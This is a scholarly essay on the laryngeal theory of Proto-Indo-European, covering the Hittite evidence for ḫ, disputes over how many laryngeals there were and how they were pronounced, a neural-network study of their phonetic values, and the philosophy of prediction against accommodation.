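Hittite also bears on Saussure's second argument, in which the *i* of Sanskrit *pavitum*, "to purify", was a trace of A at the end of the root. Several Hittite verbs have ḫ in a matching position. Jasanoff compares *tarḫ-*, "overcome", with the Sanskrit root *tari-*, and Lehmann's *Proto-Indo-European Phonology* adds *šanḫ-*, which it relates to Sanskrit *sanoti*, "gains". Jonsson doubts the second pair because *šanḫ-* usually means "seek" or "search", and he has milder doubts about the first. Hittite therefore gives some support to this argument, but less than it gives to the consonant before *a*.

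Lehmann's full list has about fifty Hittite words in which linguists had attributed ḫ to a laryngeal. He called this evidence "almost disappointing" as support for the theory, but also thought it remarkable given how few Hittite words have known Indo-European relatives.

### Where there was no ḫ

Lehmann reports that the Hittite relatives of Greek *tithēmi*, "I put", and *didōmi*, "I give", have no ḫ in the root. He suggests that the laryngeal may have disappeared before another consonant and lengthened the vowel. Hittite spelling did not mark vowel length reliably, so the tablets would show no trace of this.

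Hittite may preserve an indirect trace of A in "stand". It usually turned *t* into *z* (pronounced *ts*) before *i*, as in *tuzziš*, "army", which is related to Gothic *þiuda*, "people". Pedersen noticed that *tittianza*, which he connected with Greek *histāmi*, kept its *t*. The exception makes sense if A once came between the *t* and the *i*. But this argument, like Saussure's original ones, infers a sound from its effect on a neighbour.

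The following words show the main kinds of mismatch with a three-laryngeal theory.

| Hittite | Related word | Expected from the theory | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ed-*, "eat" | Latin *edō*, "I eat" | h₁ before *e* | *e* with no consonant |
| *dāi-*, "put" | Greek *tithēmi*, "I put" | h₁ as the source of long *ē* | A vowel alone |
| *dā-*, "take" | Greek *didōmi*, "I give" | h₃ as the source of long *ō* | A vowel alone |
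| *tāya-*, "steal" | Sanskrit *stāyu-*, "thief" | h₂ as the source of long *ā* | A vowel alone |
| *ḫulana-*, "wool" | Sanskrit *ūrṇā*, "wool" | A laryngeal after *l* | ḫ only at the start |

The absence of h₁ is the most systematic of these. Jonsson found no good case of Hittite *ḫe-* corresponding to an initial *e-* elsewhere, and several in which Hittite *e* corresponds to a PIE long *ē*. The Belgian linguist Walter Couvreur had already responded to this pattern in 1937 by proposing that h₁ never became ḫ. The rule is reasonable, since languages often lose one consonant and keep another. But if h₁ always disappeared, *ed-* would look the same whether or not h₁ had ever existed, so ḫ can't provide evidence either way.

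The evidence for h₃ is harder to judge. Hittite has *ḫaštāi*, "bone", and *ḫara-*, "eagle", beside Greek *osteon* and *ornis*, and Luwian has *ḫawi-*, "sheep", beside Latin *ovis*. These words seem to show a consonant before *o*, where h₃ should be. However, PIE also had an *o* that alternated with *e* in ordinary ablaut, and this *o* could follow h₂. Linguists can therefore reconstruct "sheep" either as *\*h₃ewi-*, in which h₃ changed the vowel, or as *\*h₂owi-*, in which the vowel was already *o*. Jonsson counted three words in which ḫ precedes the alternating *o* and two in which it precedes the other kind, so ḫ before *o* is weak evidence for a separate h₃.

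Scholars also disagree about words that begin with *a* in related languages but have no ḫ in Hittite. Jasanoff reports that Kuryłowicz noticed such cases in the 1920s and later proposed a fourth laryngeal to account for them. Jonsson looked for counterexamples of this kind and found none he considered certain. One of the best candidates was *ānt-*, "hot", which may be related to an Old Irish word for a furnace.

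Even a convincing match may directly confirm only some of the predicted laryngeals. Jonsson accepts the comparison of Hittite *ḫāššāš*, "hearth", with Latin *āra*, "altar". Jasanoff reconstructs the Hittite word as *\*h₂eh₁s-eh₂-*, with three laryngeals, but only the first appears as ḫ. The h₁ left no consonant, as usual, and the last h₂ disappeared because Anatolian lost this sound at the end of a word (speakers added the final *-š* later). Both explanations are plausible, but *ḫāššāš* is direct evidence only for the first h₂.

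### Jonsson's audit

Jonsson's 1978 book is an unusually thorough attempt to separate such observations from the rest of the theory. He admits that he was not a specialist in Hittite or Sanskrit and worked mostly from handbooks. He aimed to be equally strict with the laryngeal theory and the older account, which had simple long vowels and ə.

He first decided which Hittite words with ḫ came from PIE. He estimated that no more than a fifth of the known Hittite vocabulary did, so a resemblance to a Greek or Latin word could easily be accidental. He gave more weight to specific meanings, such as "eagle" or "bone", than to vague similarities between roots. He rejected an attempt to find the Latin preposition *ā*, "from", at the start of *ḫanna-*, "judge". He also doubted the link between *mēḫur*, "time", and Gothic *mēl*, which Lehmann had listed as evidence, because it depends on deriving "time"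 from a root meaning "measure". This left a little over twenty words that he thought were certainly or probably inherited.

He then compared the distribution of ḫ in these words with the theory's main claims:

- *Every root that seems to begin with a vowel once began with a laryngeal.* The words in *e-* do not confirm this. The match holds only where other languages have *a* or *o*.
- *Every basic long vowel comes from a short vowel and a laryngeal.* Hittite has no ḫ where PIE had *ē*. Where PIE had *ā*, it sometimes has ḫ and sometimes only a vowel, and there are few examples of either.
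- *A laryngeal is the source of the Sanskrit* i *in words like* pavitum*, and of long syllabic* r *and* l*.* Four Hittite words might show this, including *tarḫ-*, but all are somewhat uncertain. In at least two other probable cases the expected ḫ is missing.
- *A laryngeal is the source of certain extra vowels at the start of Greek words.* Greek has *astēr* where English has *star*, and Hittite has *ḫašterz*. Jonsson accepted one probable match of this kind, the word for "wind", and two possible ones. But *ḫulana-* has an initial ḫ although its Greek relative *lēnos* has no extra vowel.

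He also found one word with ḫ in the wrong place. If *laḫuwāi-*, "pour", is related to Greek *louō*, "I wash", two of its sounds must have changed places. He considered that relationship very uncertain, so the word is only weak evidence against the theory.

Jonsson concluded that the distribution of ḫ clearly supports only one of the theory's assumptions, that a consonant lay behind *a*-vowels. In his final chapter he combined this with evidence from outside Anatolian. He thought the laryngeal explanation was distinctly better than the traditional one in two cases: the *nā* of Sanskrit verbs like *punāmi*, and the rarity of PIE *a* except at the start of words. But he found it hard to explain why the lost consonants should have survived only in Anatolian, where foreign influence was especially strong.

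He judged the full theory "clearly untenable". He considered a reduced version, with A as the only laryngeal, "a possibility but no more", and did not think linguists should write roots with A as though it were proven.

Jonsson's audit makes a stronger case that Hittite left proposed laryngeals unconfirmed than that PIE lacked them. He expected ḫ to appear wherever the theory put a laryngeal, and he counted any added rule about where it disappeared against the theory. Yet sounds often survive in one position and vanish in another. The Danish linguist Hans Hendriksen had found that ḫ inside a word occurred only next to *r*, *l*, *m*, *n*, *y*, *w* and *š*, which looks like an ordinary condition on a sound change. But he worked out the condition from the same small group of words it was supposed to explain. The condition makes the missing cases less damaging to the theory, but it doesn't make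 them confirmations.

Some of Jonsson's ratings are also out of date. He called it unacceptable to compare *ḫartagga-*, a predatory animal, with Greek *arktos*, "bear", because the Hittite word's meaning was uncertain and the consonants did not match. Jasanoff accepts the comparison and attributes the mismatch to an error in the old reconstruction of the consonants, which Hittite helped to correct. This adds another word to the group with ḫ before *a*, for which Jonsson already thought the evidence was good.

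### Could Hittite have borrowed the sound?

Some opponents of the theory suggested that ḫ did not come from PIE but began as a transitional sound between vowels. The linguist Satya Swarup Misra proposed in 1968 that it began as a spelling habit borrowed from Akkadian, and that readers later started to pronounce it. Jonsson rejected both ideas. Hittite scribes wrote ḫ too consistently for a transitional sound, and a spelling habit could not explain why the other Anatolian languages have the same consonant in the same words.

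His own alternative was that Anatolian speakers took ḫ from an unknown non-Indo-European language, perhaps one related to the languages of the Caucasus. At least part of the borrowing would have happened before Anatolian split up. Most Hittite words are of unknown origin, and ḫ is common in them. Jonsson checked whether ḫ behaved differently in the words from PIE, such as by appearing in combinations not found in other words, and found that it did not. If ḫ had come from PIE, some such difference might have survived, though not necessarily.

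Jonsson also suggested how a borrowed consonant could have ended up mainly beside *a*. The foreign language might have had syllables like *ḫa* and *aḫ*, with a vowel that sounded like Anatolian *a*, and speakers might have carried the consonant over into their own words. A foreign word could also have influenced a native one with a similar meaning. He compared French *haut*, "high", which comes from Latin *altus* but probably got its *h* from a Germanic word with the same meaning. He called these suggestions rough guesses, and conceded that deriving *ḫ* from PIE was simpler if one looked only at Anatolian.

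Hittite words that begin with *a* but have no ḫ are especially hard to explain under the borrowing hypothesis. The verb *epp-*, "seize", has the plural *appanzi*, "they seize", and *ešzi*, "he is", has the plural *ašanzi*, "they are". If ḫ had spread to words because they contained *a*, one might expect it here too. But these verbs have *e* in their strong forms and, like other roots in *e-*, they lack ḫ. So the presence of ḫ depends on a difference between older vowels that is partly invisible in Hittite. Supporters of borrowing could answer that the *a* of *appanzi* arose after speakers adopted ḫ, or sounded different at the time, but they would need evidence for this.

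Jasanoff judges that all attempts to explain ḫ as secondary had failed by the mid-1960s, and that the need for a laryngeal that produced *a* was "inescapable". He cites the work of the Austrian linguist Heinz Kronasser as an example and does not discuss Jonsson's later proposal. That proposal has the same basic weakness as its predecessors, because it allows ḫ to enter almost any word with a suitable vowel. The laryngeal theory, by contrast, had given a reason to expect ḫ in *ḫant-* and *paḫḫur* before anyone made the comparison.

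### Did h₁ survive as a glottal stop?

The linguist Alwin Kloekhorst has argued that h₁ did leave a consonant in Hittite, and that scholars had overlooked it because the scribes had no separate sign for it. He thinks it was a glottal stop, the catch in the throat in the middle of *uh-oh*. In *Evidence for a phonemic glottal stop in Hittite* (2022), he argues for it in two positions, between vowels and at the start of a word before a vowel.

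Kloekhorst argues from a change in spelling that early Hittite kept h₁ as a glottal stop between vowels. Early scribes wrote "he turns" as *ne-e-a* and "it is cooking" as *zé-e-a-ri*, and later scribes wrote *ne-e-ya* and *zé-e-ya-ri*. He reconstructs h₁ before the *a* in both verbs and argues that the *y* appeared after speakers lost the stop. Babylonian scribes spelled a glottal stop the same way as the early Hittite scribes, as in *da-i-ku* for *dā'iku*, "murderer".

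Elisabeth Rieken objected that early scribes often left out a *y* between vowels, even in words that never had a laryngeal. Kloekhorst replies that they did so only when a consonant closed the following syllable, and that he has found only two real exceptions in all the Hittite texts. A reviewer suggested that the two vowels in *ne-e-a* might have stood next to each other with no consonant between them. In reply, Kloekhorst cites the participle *ne-e-a-an-t-*, "turned", which has an extra sign for *a*. An extra vowel sign normally marks a long, stressed vowel, but here the stress was on the *e*. A glottal stop would explain the sign, although the argument depends on very few words. He also cites the early spelling of "rains", but he reconstructs the lost sound there as h₃, which he believes had merged with h₁ in that position.

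The case for a glottal stop at the start of words is weaker. Kloekhorst interprets the doubled vowel sign in *e-eš-zi*, "he is", as evidence of the stop. Weeden (2011), in *Spelling, phonology and etymology in Hittite historical linguistics*, objects that Babylonian scribes did not use initial vowel signs in this way. He also sees a risk of circularity, because Kloekhorst derives the spelling rules from reconstructed word forms and then uses the rules to support the reconstructions. Weeden asks for evidence from words that were not used to derive the rules. He adds that if Hittite speakers put a glottal stop before every initial vowel, as speakers of many languages do, the stop would not distinguish words and so would not be a separate consonant of Hittite.

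Kloekhorst has since given up part of the claim. He no longer assumes a glottal stop before consonants, as he once did in *ašanzi*, and he concedes that his Babylonian examples for the start of words were wrong. He maintains that Hittite could have had an initial glottal stop even if Babylonian did not, which is true but not evidence that it did. Craig Melchert says there is no evidence for the initial stop, and Yates (2016) argues that no doubled vowel spelling in Hittite represents a glottal stop. Recent descriptions of Hittite sounds leave out the glottal stop, but Zsolt Simon has supported Kloekhorst and extended the idea to Luwian.

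Luwian may provide its own evidence, since it has a separate hieroglyphic script with two signs for *a*. Kloekhorst proposed in 2004 that one of them stood for a glottal stop followed by *a*. Scholars had by then discovered that early scribes sometimes wrote a word's first *a* at its end, which Weeden says requires a thorough revision of the proposal. Melchert returned to the two signs in *Initial a- and á- in Hieroglyphic Luwian* (2024).

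Even if Kloekhorst is right about the words with *e-a*, those words would not confirm h₁ as strongly as *ḫant-* confirmed h₂. Scholars knew that ḫ was a consonant before they connected it with the theory, but a reader who had never heard of h₁ would be much less likely to find a glottal stop in *ne-e-a*.

### Scoring the claims separately

Hittite most clearly supports the consonant that Møller and Cuny had argued for, which Saussure had not predicted in 1879. It offers little support for Saussure's claim that *ē* as well as *ā* could come from *e* + A, because ḫ is generally missing where PIE had *ē*.

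The number of laryngeals still depends mostly on reasoning from patterns. Couvreur hoped to distinguish laryngeals by whether the scribes wrote ḫ once or twice. But Hendriksen found that they tended to write it once after *e*, as they did with several other consonants, so the spelling may reflect the preceding vowel. Jasanoff says that accepting one laryngeal in practice meant accepting three. Once *stā-*, "stand", becomes *\*steh₂-*, the parallel roots for "put" and "give" should become *\*dheh₁-* and *\*deh₃-*. This is a good argument, and Hittite strengthens it by supporting one of the three laryngeals, but the other two are still inferred.

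The pronunciation of the laryngeals is also less certain than the letter ḫ may suggest. Judging by how Akkadian used the signs, Hittite ḫ was probably a rough sound made at the back of the mouth, and Jonsson thought such a sound could plausibly lengthen a vowel when it disappeared. But h₂ may have changed between PIE and Hittite, and ḫ provides little evidence of how speakers pronounced h₁ or h₃.

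| Claim | Who made it | Evidence from Hittite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: PIE had a lost sound associated with *a* and *ā* | Saussure | ḫ in *ḫant-*, *paḫḫur* and other words | Strongly supported |
| Position: before an initial *a* | Saussure put A there; Møller added a following *e* | ḫ in most good comparisons | Strongly supported |
| Position: after the vowel, as the source of *ā* | Saussure | ḫ in some words but not in others | Partly supported |
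| Position: at the end of roots with the Sanskrit *i* | Saussure | ḫ in *tarḫ-* and a few less certain words | Partly supported |
| Long *ō* comes from *e* + O (h₃) | Saussure | No ḫ in the root for "give" | Unconfirmed |
| Long *ē* comes from *e* + E (h₁) | Møller | No ḫ; a disputed glottal stop in other words | Unconfirmed |
| Number: three lost sounds | Møller; Saussure had two | One clear consonant; h₁ and h₃ disputed | Unconfirmed |
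| Nature: the lost sounds were consonants | Møller, then Pedersen and Cuny | ḫ is a consonant | Strongly supported for h₂ only |
| Pronunciation: consonants made in the throat | Møller; Saussure made no claim | ḫ was probably made at the back of the mouth | Roughly supported for h₂; open for the others |

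## What happened to the theory after the confirmation?

Linguists accepted the theory slowly. In the years up to 1935, Kuryłowicz applied laryngeals to problems in Greek and in Indo-Iranian, the branch that includes Sanskrit, and the French linguist Émile Benveniste built an influential theory of the PIE root on them. German scholars mostly held back. Jasanoff, in *The Impact of Hittite and Tocharian*, attributes this partly to national loyalty, since the theory had French backing and challenged what could pass for the German national school. Hostile remarks continued into the 1960s, while the theory's supporters disagreed widely about how many laryngeals there were. By the 1970s nearly every mainstream specialist accepted some form of the theory, although Jonsson's audit shows that it still had informed critics.

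### From three laryngeals to eight

Kuryłowicz proposed the first addition, a fourth laryngeal (h₄), to explain Hittite words that seemed to begin with a plain *a* instead of the expected ḫ. Like h₂, it turned *e* into *a*, but it disappeared in Hittite. One possible example is *alpā-*, "cloud", compared with the root of Latin *albus*, "white". *Uvular Stops or a Glottal Fricative?* (Kümmel 2019) lists it with a question mark.

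Adding h₄ saved the rule that every initial *a* came from a laryngeal and *e*, but it made the theory much harder to test. With h₂ alone, a Hittite word beginning with *a-* was a potential counterexample. With h₄ as well, a linguist could write h₂ if the word had ḫ and h₄ if it did not, so no word of this type could contradict the theory. h₄ also had no distinct effect in Greek or Latin that could identify it.

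Linguists proposed more laryngeals as they tried to work out how speakers had pronounced the existing ones. The American linguist Edgar Sturtevant adopted h₄ and, drawing on ideas from his colleague Edward Sapir, suggested how each of the four was pronounced. Many linguists of the 1950s expected sounds to come in pairs that differ in a single property, as English *b* and *p* differ in voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords. If one laryngeal was voiced, they looked for a voiceless partner. In 1953 the French linguist André Martinet proposed that speakers had rounded their lips for h₃, and that it sometimes became *w*. Others soon divided this rounded laryngeal into a voiced and a voiceless one, then added a matching pair made near the hard palate. In 1960 Jaan Puhvel proposed eight laryngeals.

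Jasanoff calls the decade after Martinet's article the climax of "laryngeal mania", when supporters thought laryngeals might solve almost any puzzle in the daughter languages. Some also used them to remove other sounds from PIE. They succeeded with voiceless aspirates such as *th*, which they analysed as an ordinary consonant followed by h₂. They had less success eliminating the vowel *a*, the remaining long vowels and even the difference between *e* and *o*.

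Hittite had given linguists good evidence for one lost consonant, which made it more plausible that PIE had lost others. But each new laryngeal still needed traces of its own that the existing ones could not explain. The case for the palatal pair rested largely on symmetry, which is weak evidence because real sound systems have gaps (English *h*, for example, has no voiced partner). A similar problem arises with sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations using a learned dictionary of features. The number of features depends partly on how large a dictionary the researcher chooses.

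### The Greek *k*-perfect

Sturtevant's explanation of a Greek verb form shows how a laryngeal could seem to work perfectly and still be the wrong answer. The form is the perfect, which usually describes a state that results from an earlier action. In some verbs it contains a *k*, as in *tethēka*, "I have put", and *hestāka*, "I stand". The *k* is not part of the roots, *thē-* and *stā-*, so linguists wanted to know where it came from.

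In 1940 Sturtevant, following Sapir, derived it from two laryngeals in a row. The root "put" ended in h₁, and the perfect ending for "I" was *\*-h₂a*, so the two met in the middle of the word. Sturtevant proposed that a very early sound change had produced a *k*-like consonant in this cluster:

\*-dheh₁-h₂a → \*-dhēka → Greek *te-thēka*

The *k* would then have spread from "I have put" to the forms for "you" and "he" or "she", whose endings did not begin with h₂. The same explanation could apply to "stand" if its root ended in h₄. Jasanoff calls the argument "formally impeccable", because analogy could account for every obvious exception.

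However, Greek has the same *k* in another past tense, the aorist, as in *ethēka*, "I put". The aorist ending for "I" was originally *\*-m*, so there was no second laryngeal to form the cluster. This *k* is also old, because *ethēka* corresponds closely to Latin *fēcī*, "I made". The long *ē* in both words shows that they were not originally perfects that acquired *k* by Sturtevant's rule. Greek speakers instead extended the *k* of the aorist to the perfect, creating forms like *tethēka* long after the proposed sound change. The original source of the *k* is a separate question.

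Sturtevant's rule was regular, but that did not show it was right, because a rule can fit a set of forms exactly even if none of them existed when it was supposed to operate. He needed evidence that the *k*-perfect was old, and the rule assumed this. The fit was also less impressive than it looked. There were few places to test the rule, because it applied only where a laryngeal at the end of a root met one particular ending. The exceptions could be attributed to analogy, and "stand" worked best with h₄, a laryngeal that had little independent support. The rule also explained only the *k* that had prompted it, whereas Saussure's A had connected two apparently unrelated facts about 21 Sanskrit verbs.

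Martinet similarly derived the *v* in Latin perfects such as *strāvit*, "spread", from his rounded laryngeal. Such proposals lost their appeal when linguists began to treat laryngeals as ordinary consonants, which should not have a special outcome for each obscure ending. From the 1960s specialists also used analogy and the written history of each language more carefully.

### Why three?

By the mid-1960s most scholars were returning to the three laryngeals of Møller's system. Hittite clearly supported only h₂, but the parallel between the roots for "put", "stand" and "give" made it hard to posit just one laryngeal. Another group of roots, traditionally written with a final ə, had the same threefold division.

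| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots with a long vowel | *\*dhē-*, "put" → *\*dheh₁-* | *\*stā-*, "stand" → *\*steh₂-* | *\*dō-*, "give" → *\*deh₃-* |
| Roots with a final ə | *\*genə-*, "beget" → *\*genh₁-* | *\*terə-*, "overcome" → *\*terh₂-* | *\*sterə-*, "spread out" → *\*sterh₃-* |
| Greek words with a vowel from an initial laryngeal | *eruthros*, "red" | *astēr*, "star" | *omphalos*, "navel" |

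The Greek words in the last row come from Hartmann (2021), *The phonetic value of the Proto-Indo-European laryngeals*. Greek has three different vowels at the start of words, before a consonant, where the theory puts the three laryngeals. These vowels match the short vowels in *thetos*, *statos* and *dotos*, the adjectives formed from the verbs for "put", "stand" and "give".

A linguist who accepted only h₂ would therefore have to explain one pattern by a lost consonant in the middle column and by original vowels in the others. Although h₁ and h₃ are still inferred, they have much better support than h₄ because each has its own traces outside Hittite. The same patterns give no reason to posit more than three laryngeals.

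### The case for a single laryngeal

A few linguists preferred to reconstruct only one laryngeal. Ladislav Zgusta suggested this in 1951, and Oswald Szemerényi developed the idea from 1967. Szemerényi reconstructed a consonant, *h*, wherever Hittite had an inherited ḫ, and thought that it did not affect the quality of neighbouring vowels. In his view, PIE had *e*, *a* and *o*, both short and long. The word for "eat" therefore began with *e*, and he did not need an h₁, which no language had kept as a consonant.

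*Optimizing the Laryngeal Theory* (Pyysalo and Janhunen, 2019) compared this proposal with three others. It identified six ways in which the beginning of a Hittite word can correspond to the beginning of its relatives in other languages, then listed how each model reconstructs them. Heiner Eichner's model and the one it attributes to Craig Melchert and Helmut Rix both have three laryngeals, but disagree about whether Hittite kept h₃ at the start of a word. The comparison uses the 1965 version of Puhvel's model, which has six laryngeals. Capital H marks the three of these that Hittite kept.

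| Hittite | Elsewhere | Example | Puhvel | Eichner | Melchert and Rix | Szemerényi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ḫe-* | *e-* | *ḫegur*, "rock sanctuary"; Sanskrit *agra-*, "tip" (disputed) | H₁e | h₂ē | h₂ē | he |
| *ḫa-* | *a-* | *ḫant-*, "front"; Latin *ante* | H₂e | h₂e | h₂e | ha |
| *ḫa-* | *o-* | *ḫaštāi*, "bone"; Greek *osteon* | H₃e | h₂o | h₃e | ho |
| *e-* | *e-* | *eš-*, "be"; Latin *est*, "is" | h₁e | h₁e | h₁e | e |
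| *a-* | *a-* | *alpā-*, "cloud"; Latin *albus*, "white" (disputed) | h₂e | h₁a | h₁a | a |
| *a-* | *o-* | *adeš-*, "axe"; Old English *adesa*, "adze", with *a* from *o* | h₃e | h₃e | h₁o | o |

Pyysalo and Janhunen compared the reconstructions in each row by the number of sound changes they required. In the last row, Puhvel and Eichner's reconstruction requires three changes to reach the Hittite form: h₃ turns *e* into *o*, h₃ disappears, and *o* becomes *a*. The reconstruction with h₁*o* requires only two. They combined the entries with the fewest changes into an "optimized" theory with two laryngeals and compared it with Szemerényi's model. Szemerényi's model required fewer changes in every row, because a word that never had h₁ does not need a rule for losing it.

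The test is biased toward this result because it considers only the beginnings of words. It leaves out the alternation inside roots such as "put" and "give", which was the main reason for positing h₁ and h₃. Counting changes row by row also puts a general rule at a disadvantage. The rule that h₂ turns *e* into *a* is a single assumption, but it applies to many words and also helps explain *stā-*.

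Pyysalo and Janhunen also concede that Szemerényi cannot explain what they call the "core result" of the laryngeal theory, that Saussure's A and Hittite ḫ occur in the same places. If *h* had no effect on vowels, its association with *a* is just a fact about PIE vocabulary. Szemerényi's model is simpler partly because it does not make the prediction that Hittite confirmed.

Their criticism of the three-laryngeal models is stronger. Eichner explained Hittite words that begin with *ḫe-* by proposing that h₂ did not affect a long *ē*. But Hittite spelling did not reliably mark length, so linguists cannot check whether these words had a long vowel. Kümmel suggests other origins for most of the examples, and thinks that *ḫegur* is a loan from Sumerian. If he is right, fewer words need Eichner's rule, so there is less evidence for it.

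*System PIE* (Pyysalo 2013) tried to restore the connection with *a* while keeping a single laryngeal, *h*. This *h* always comes directly before or after an *a* and can be voiced or voiceless. Kümmel objects that this amounts to four variants, with no known rule for where each occurs.

He counts the reconstructed forms and assumptions each approach needs to explain the word for "hundred" (Latin *centum*, Sanskrit *śatam*, Gothic *hund*, Lithuanian *šimtas*). The traditional account needs one PIE form and nine assumptions about later sound changes. Pyysalo's needs seven PIE forms and three such assumptions, so both total ten. However, the traditional sound laws also apply to other words with the same kind of nasal consonant, so each further word adds one reconstructed form to the traditional account and up to seven to Pyysalo's. For six words, the totals are 15 and as many as 45.

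### Stops or fricatives?

Linguists who agree that there were three laryngeals still disagree about how these were pronounced. One dispute is whether h₂ and h₃ were stops, which block the air as *k* does, or fricatives, which let it through with friction like the *ch* of *loch*. Many specialists now think Hittite ḫ, and the same consonant in Luwian, was a uvular fricative, made with the tongue further back than for *k*. They base this on how neighbouring peoples wrote names that contained it.

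Kloekhorst (2018), in *Anatolian evidence suggests that the Indo-European laryngeals \*h₂ and \*h₃ were uvular stops*, accepts this for Hittite and Luwian but argues that the original sounds were stops. His main evidence comes from Lycian and Carian, two later Anatolian languages. The Luwian word for "king" is *ḫantawati-*, and its Lycian relative begins with a letter that stood for *k*, to judge by the way Greeks wrote Lycian names. Carian also has *k* here. Kloekhorst considers three possible sources for these sounds:

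- *A uvular fricative.* Lycian and Carian would have hardened it into a plain *k* in all positions, a change for which he finds no reliable parallel.
- *An ordinary* k*.* Luwian would have turned it into a fricative, but Luwian kept the *k* it inherited in words such as *karš-*, "cut".
- *A uvular stop.* Lycian and Carian would have moved it forward to *k*, and Luwian would have made it a fricative. Both changes have parallels in Turkic languages.

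Hittite provides some further support for the view that h₂ was originally a stop. Between vowels, scribes normally wrote the reflex of h₂ double, as they did with old voiceless stops such as *t*, whereas they wrote the old fricative *s* single. Hittite speakers also added a vowel before *s* + ḫ at the start of a word, as they did before *s* and a stop. Kloekhorst considers the double spelling the stronger argument. He admits that, on his account, the stop must have become a fricative independently in Hittite and Luwian, but the same change happened independently in several Turkic languages.

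Kümmel, who had previously reconstructed uvular fricatives, takes Kloekhorst's proposal seriously but disagrees with some details. Kloekhorst treats h₃ as h₂ with rounded lips, which keeps part of Martinet's idea. Kümmel replies that Anatolian shows no trace of this rounding, even though it preserved rounding in other consonants. He also suggests that Lycian and Carian could have acquired *k* through contact with another language that lacked the fricative. Kloekhorst had already considered this kind of explanation and objected that Lycian still had other fricatives.

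In *On new reconstructions of PIE "laryngeals", especially as uvular stops* (2022), Kümmel concludes that h₂ and h₃ may originally have been stops but could have become fricatives within PIE. The stop and fricative reconstructions may therefore describe different stages of the same language. The later languages provide little evidence of when the change happened.

### Predicting a sound from its neighbours

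Hartmann's 2021 study used neural networks instead. Speakers adjust each sound to the ones around it, and languages allow some combinations more readily than others, so a sound's neighbours carry some information about it. Hartmann wanted to know whether this information was enough to identify a sound whose pronunciation nobody knows.

The data came from 1,483 PIE entries in Wiktionary. Hartmann cut each word into overlapping groups of three sounds and described each sound by a list of properties, such as whether it was voiced or made with the lips. For each property, a separate network predicted whether the middle sound had that property, using only the first and third sounds. Hartmann trained each network 100 times on 6,236 examples of known sounds, less a fifth that were kept for testing. The networks then made predictions for 199 examples of h₁, 348 of h₂ and 106 of h₃.

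Before this, Hartmann tried the method on German, where the answers are known. Hartmann trained the networks without one sound, then had them identify its properties. They got all 13 right for *p*, 11 of 13 for *r*, and 8 of 10 and 6 of 10 for two long vowels. When the German sample was as small as the PIE data, the total fell only from 38 to 37 out of 46. These scores need a baseline, however. *Predicting historical phonetic features using deep neural networks* (Hartmann 2019) lists only three properties that *p* has, so answering "no" every time would have scored 10 of 13. Because a laryngeal might have been unlike any known PIE consonant, Hartmann also tested the networks after withholding all the German sounds made in one part of the mouth. They got 15 of 20 predictions right.

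The next table, calculated from Hartmann's averages, gives the percentage of examples in which the PIE networks predicted each property. A good network should score high in the first column and low in the second.

| Property | Known sounds that have it | Known sounds that lack it | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consonant | 93 | 8 | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| Made with the front of the tongue | 63 | 24 | 24 | 34 | 29 |
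| Voiced | 83 | 33 | 63 | 71 | 59 |
| Velar, like *k* | 67 | 26 | 57 | 47 | 61 |
| Further back than velar | 71 | 29 | 50 | 44 | 47 |
| Made with the lips | 71 | 32 | 58 | 52 | 57 |
| Aspirated | 70 | 25 | 56 | 45 | 52 |

Hartmann interprets h₂ and h₃ as voiced fricatives, with h₂ made deep in the throat and h₃ made further forward with rounded lips. The predictions for h₁ suggest a voiced velar with rounded lips and aspiration, which would be an unusually complex sound. Most specialists think h₁ was a glottal stop or an *h*. Hartmann suggests that it had been velar at an earlier stage and that neighbouring sounds still reflected this. That is possible, but this explanation makes it hard to count a surprising prediction against the method.

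The networks clearly classify all three laryngeals as consonants and, somewhat less clearly, as sounds made without the front of the tongue. The other results are much less decisive. The networks label known velars as velar in 67% of examples and other consonants as velar in 26%. The figures for h₁ (57%) and h₂ (47%) both fall between these, but Hartmann sets the cutoff at 50%, so h₁ counts as velar and h₂ does not. The differences are statistically significant across the 100 training runs, but all the runs use the same reconstructed words, so the significance tests mainly show that retraining gives similar results.

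The study also cannot settle whether the laryngeals were stops or fricatives. PIE has only one other fricative, *s*, so a network trained to recognise fricatives would only have learned to recognise *s*. In a separate analysis, Hartmann found that laryngeals occur in similar surroundings to *s*, which makes it somewhat less likely that they were stops.

It also cannot show how many laryngeals there were, since the Wiktionary entries already contain all three. Even the result for "consonant" is weaker evidence than it looks, because linguists placed h₁ where a consonant would fit their account of the root. Its neighbours would therefore probably suggest a consonant whether or not PIE speakers ever pronounced one there.

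## How much does a confirmation of this kind prove?

Laryngeal theory is famous because Saussure proposed it almost fifty years before the Hittite evidence came. If linguists had been able to read Hittite in 1879, Saussure could have built the same theory to fit the same words, but nobody would have called it a prediction. Philosophers disagree about whether the theory would have had weaker support in that case.

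### Does it matter which came first?

*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) defines the "predictivist thesis" as the view that evidence confirms a theory less strongly if the evidence was already known when the theory appeared. Maher counts Leibniz, William Whewell and Karl Popper among its supporters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should carry no special weight with scientists.

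In 1921 John Maynard Keynes suggested why predictions seem more persuasive than they are. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has another reason for it. That reason and the data both support the hypothesis, but the order in which they came adds no support, and a guess made without such a reason is no better supported for coming before the data. Saussure had good reasons to posit A from the Greek and Sanskrit alternations. On Keynes's view, these reasons and the Hittite words together would have supported A just as strongly if the Hittite words had already been known in 1879.

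Maher's main argument for the predictivist thesis is a thought experiment. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both end up with the same list, but the second person's last prediction seems far more credible. Maher argues that the second person probably has a reliable method, since the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹. Marc Lange objects that this depends on the sequence looking random. If heads and tails had strictly alternated, anyone could see the pattern, and both predictions would be about equally credible.

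Peter Lipton's more practical argument is that a scientist who already knows the data may fudge a theory to fit them without noticing how unnatural the result is. Saussure could not have done this with Hittite, and a linguist in 1927 could be sure of that without checking every step of the *Mémoire*. On this argument, the order of events matters only as evidence of how good the theory is. Philosophers call this position weak predictivism, and even some critics of predictivism accept a version of it. The stronger claim, that prediction is better in itself, is still disputed, and Douglas and Magnus's *State of the field* describes considerable disagreement about the value of successful predictions.

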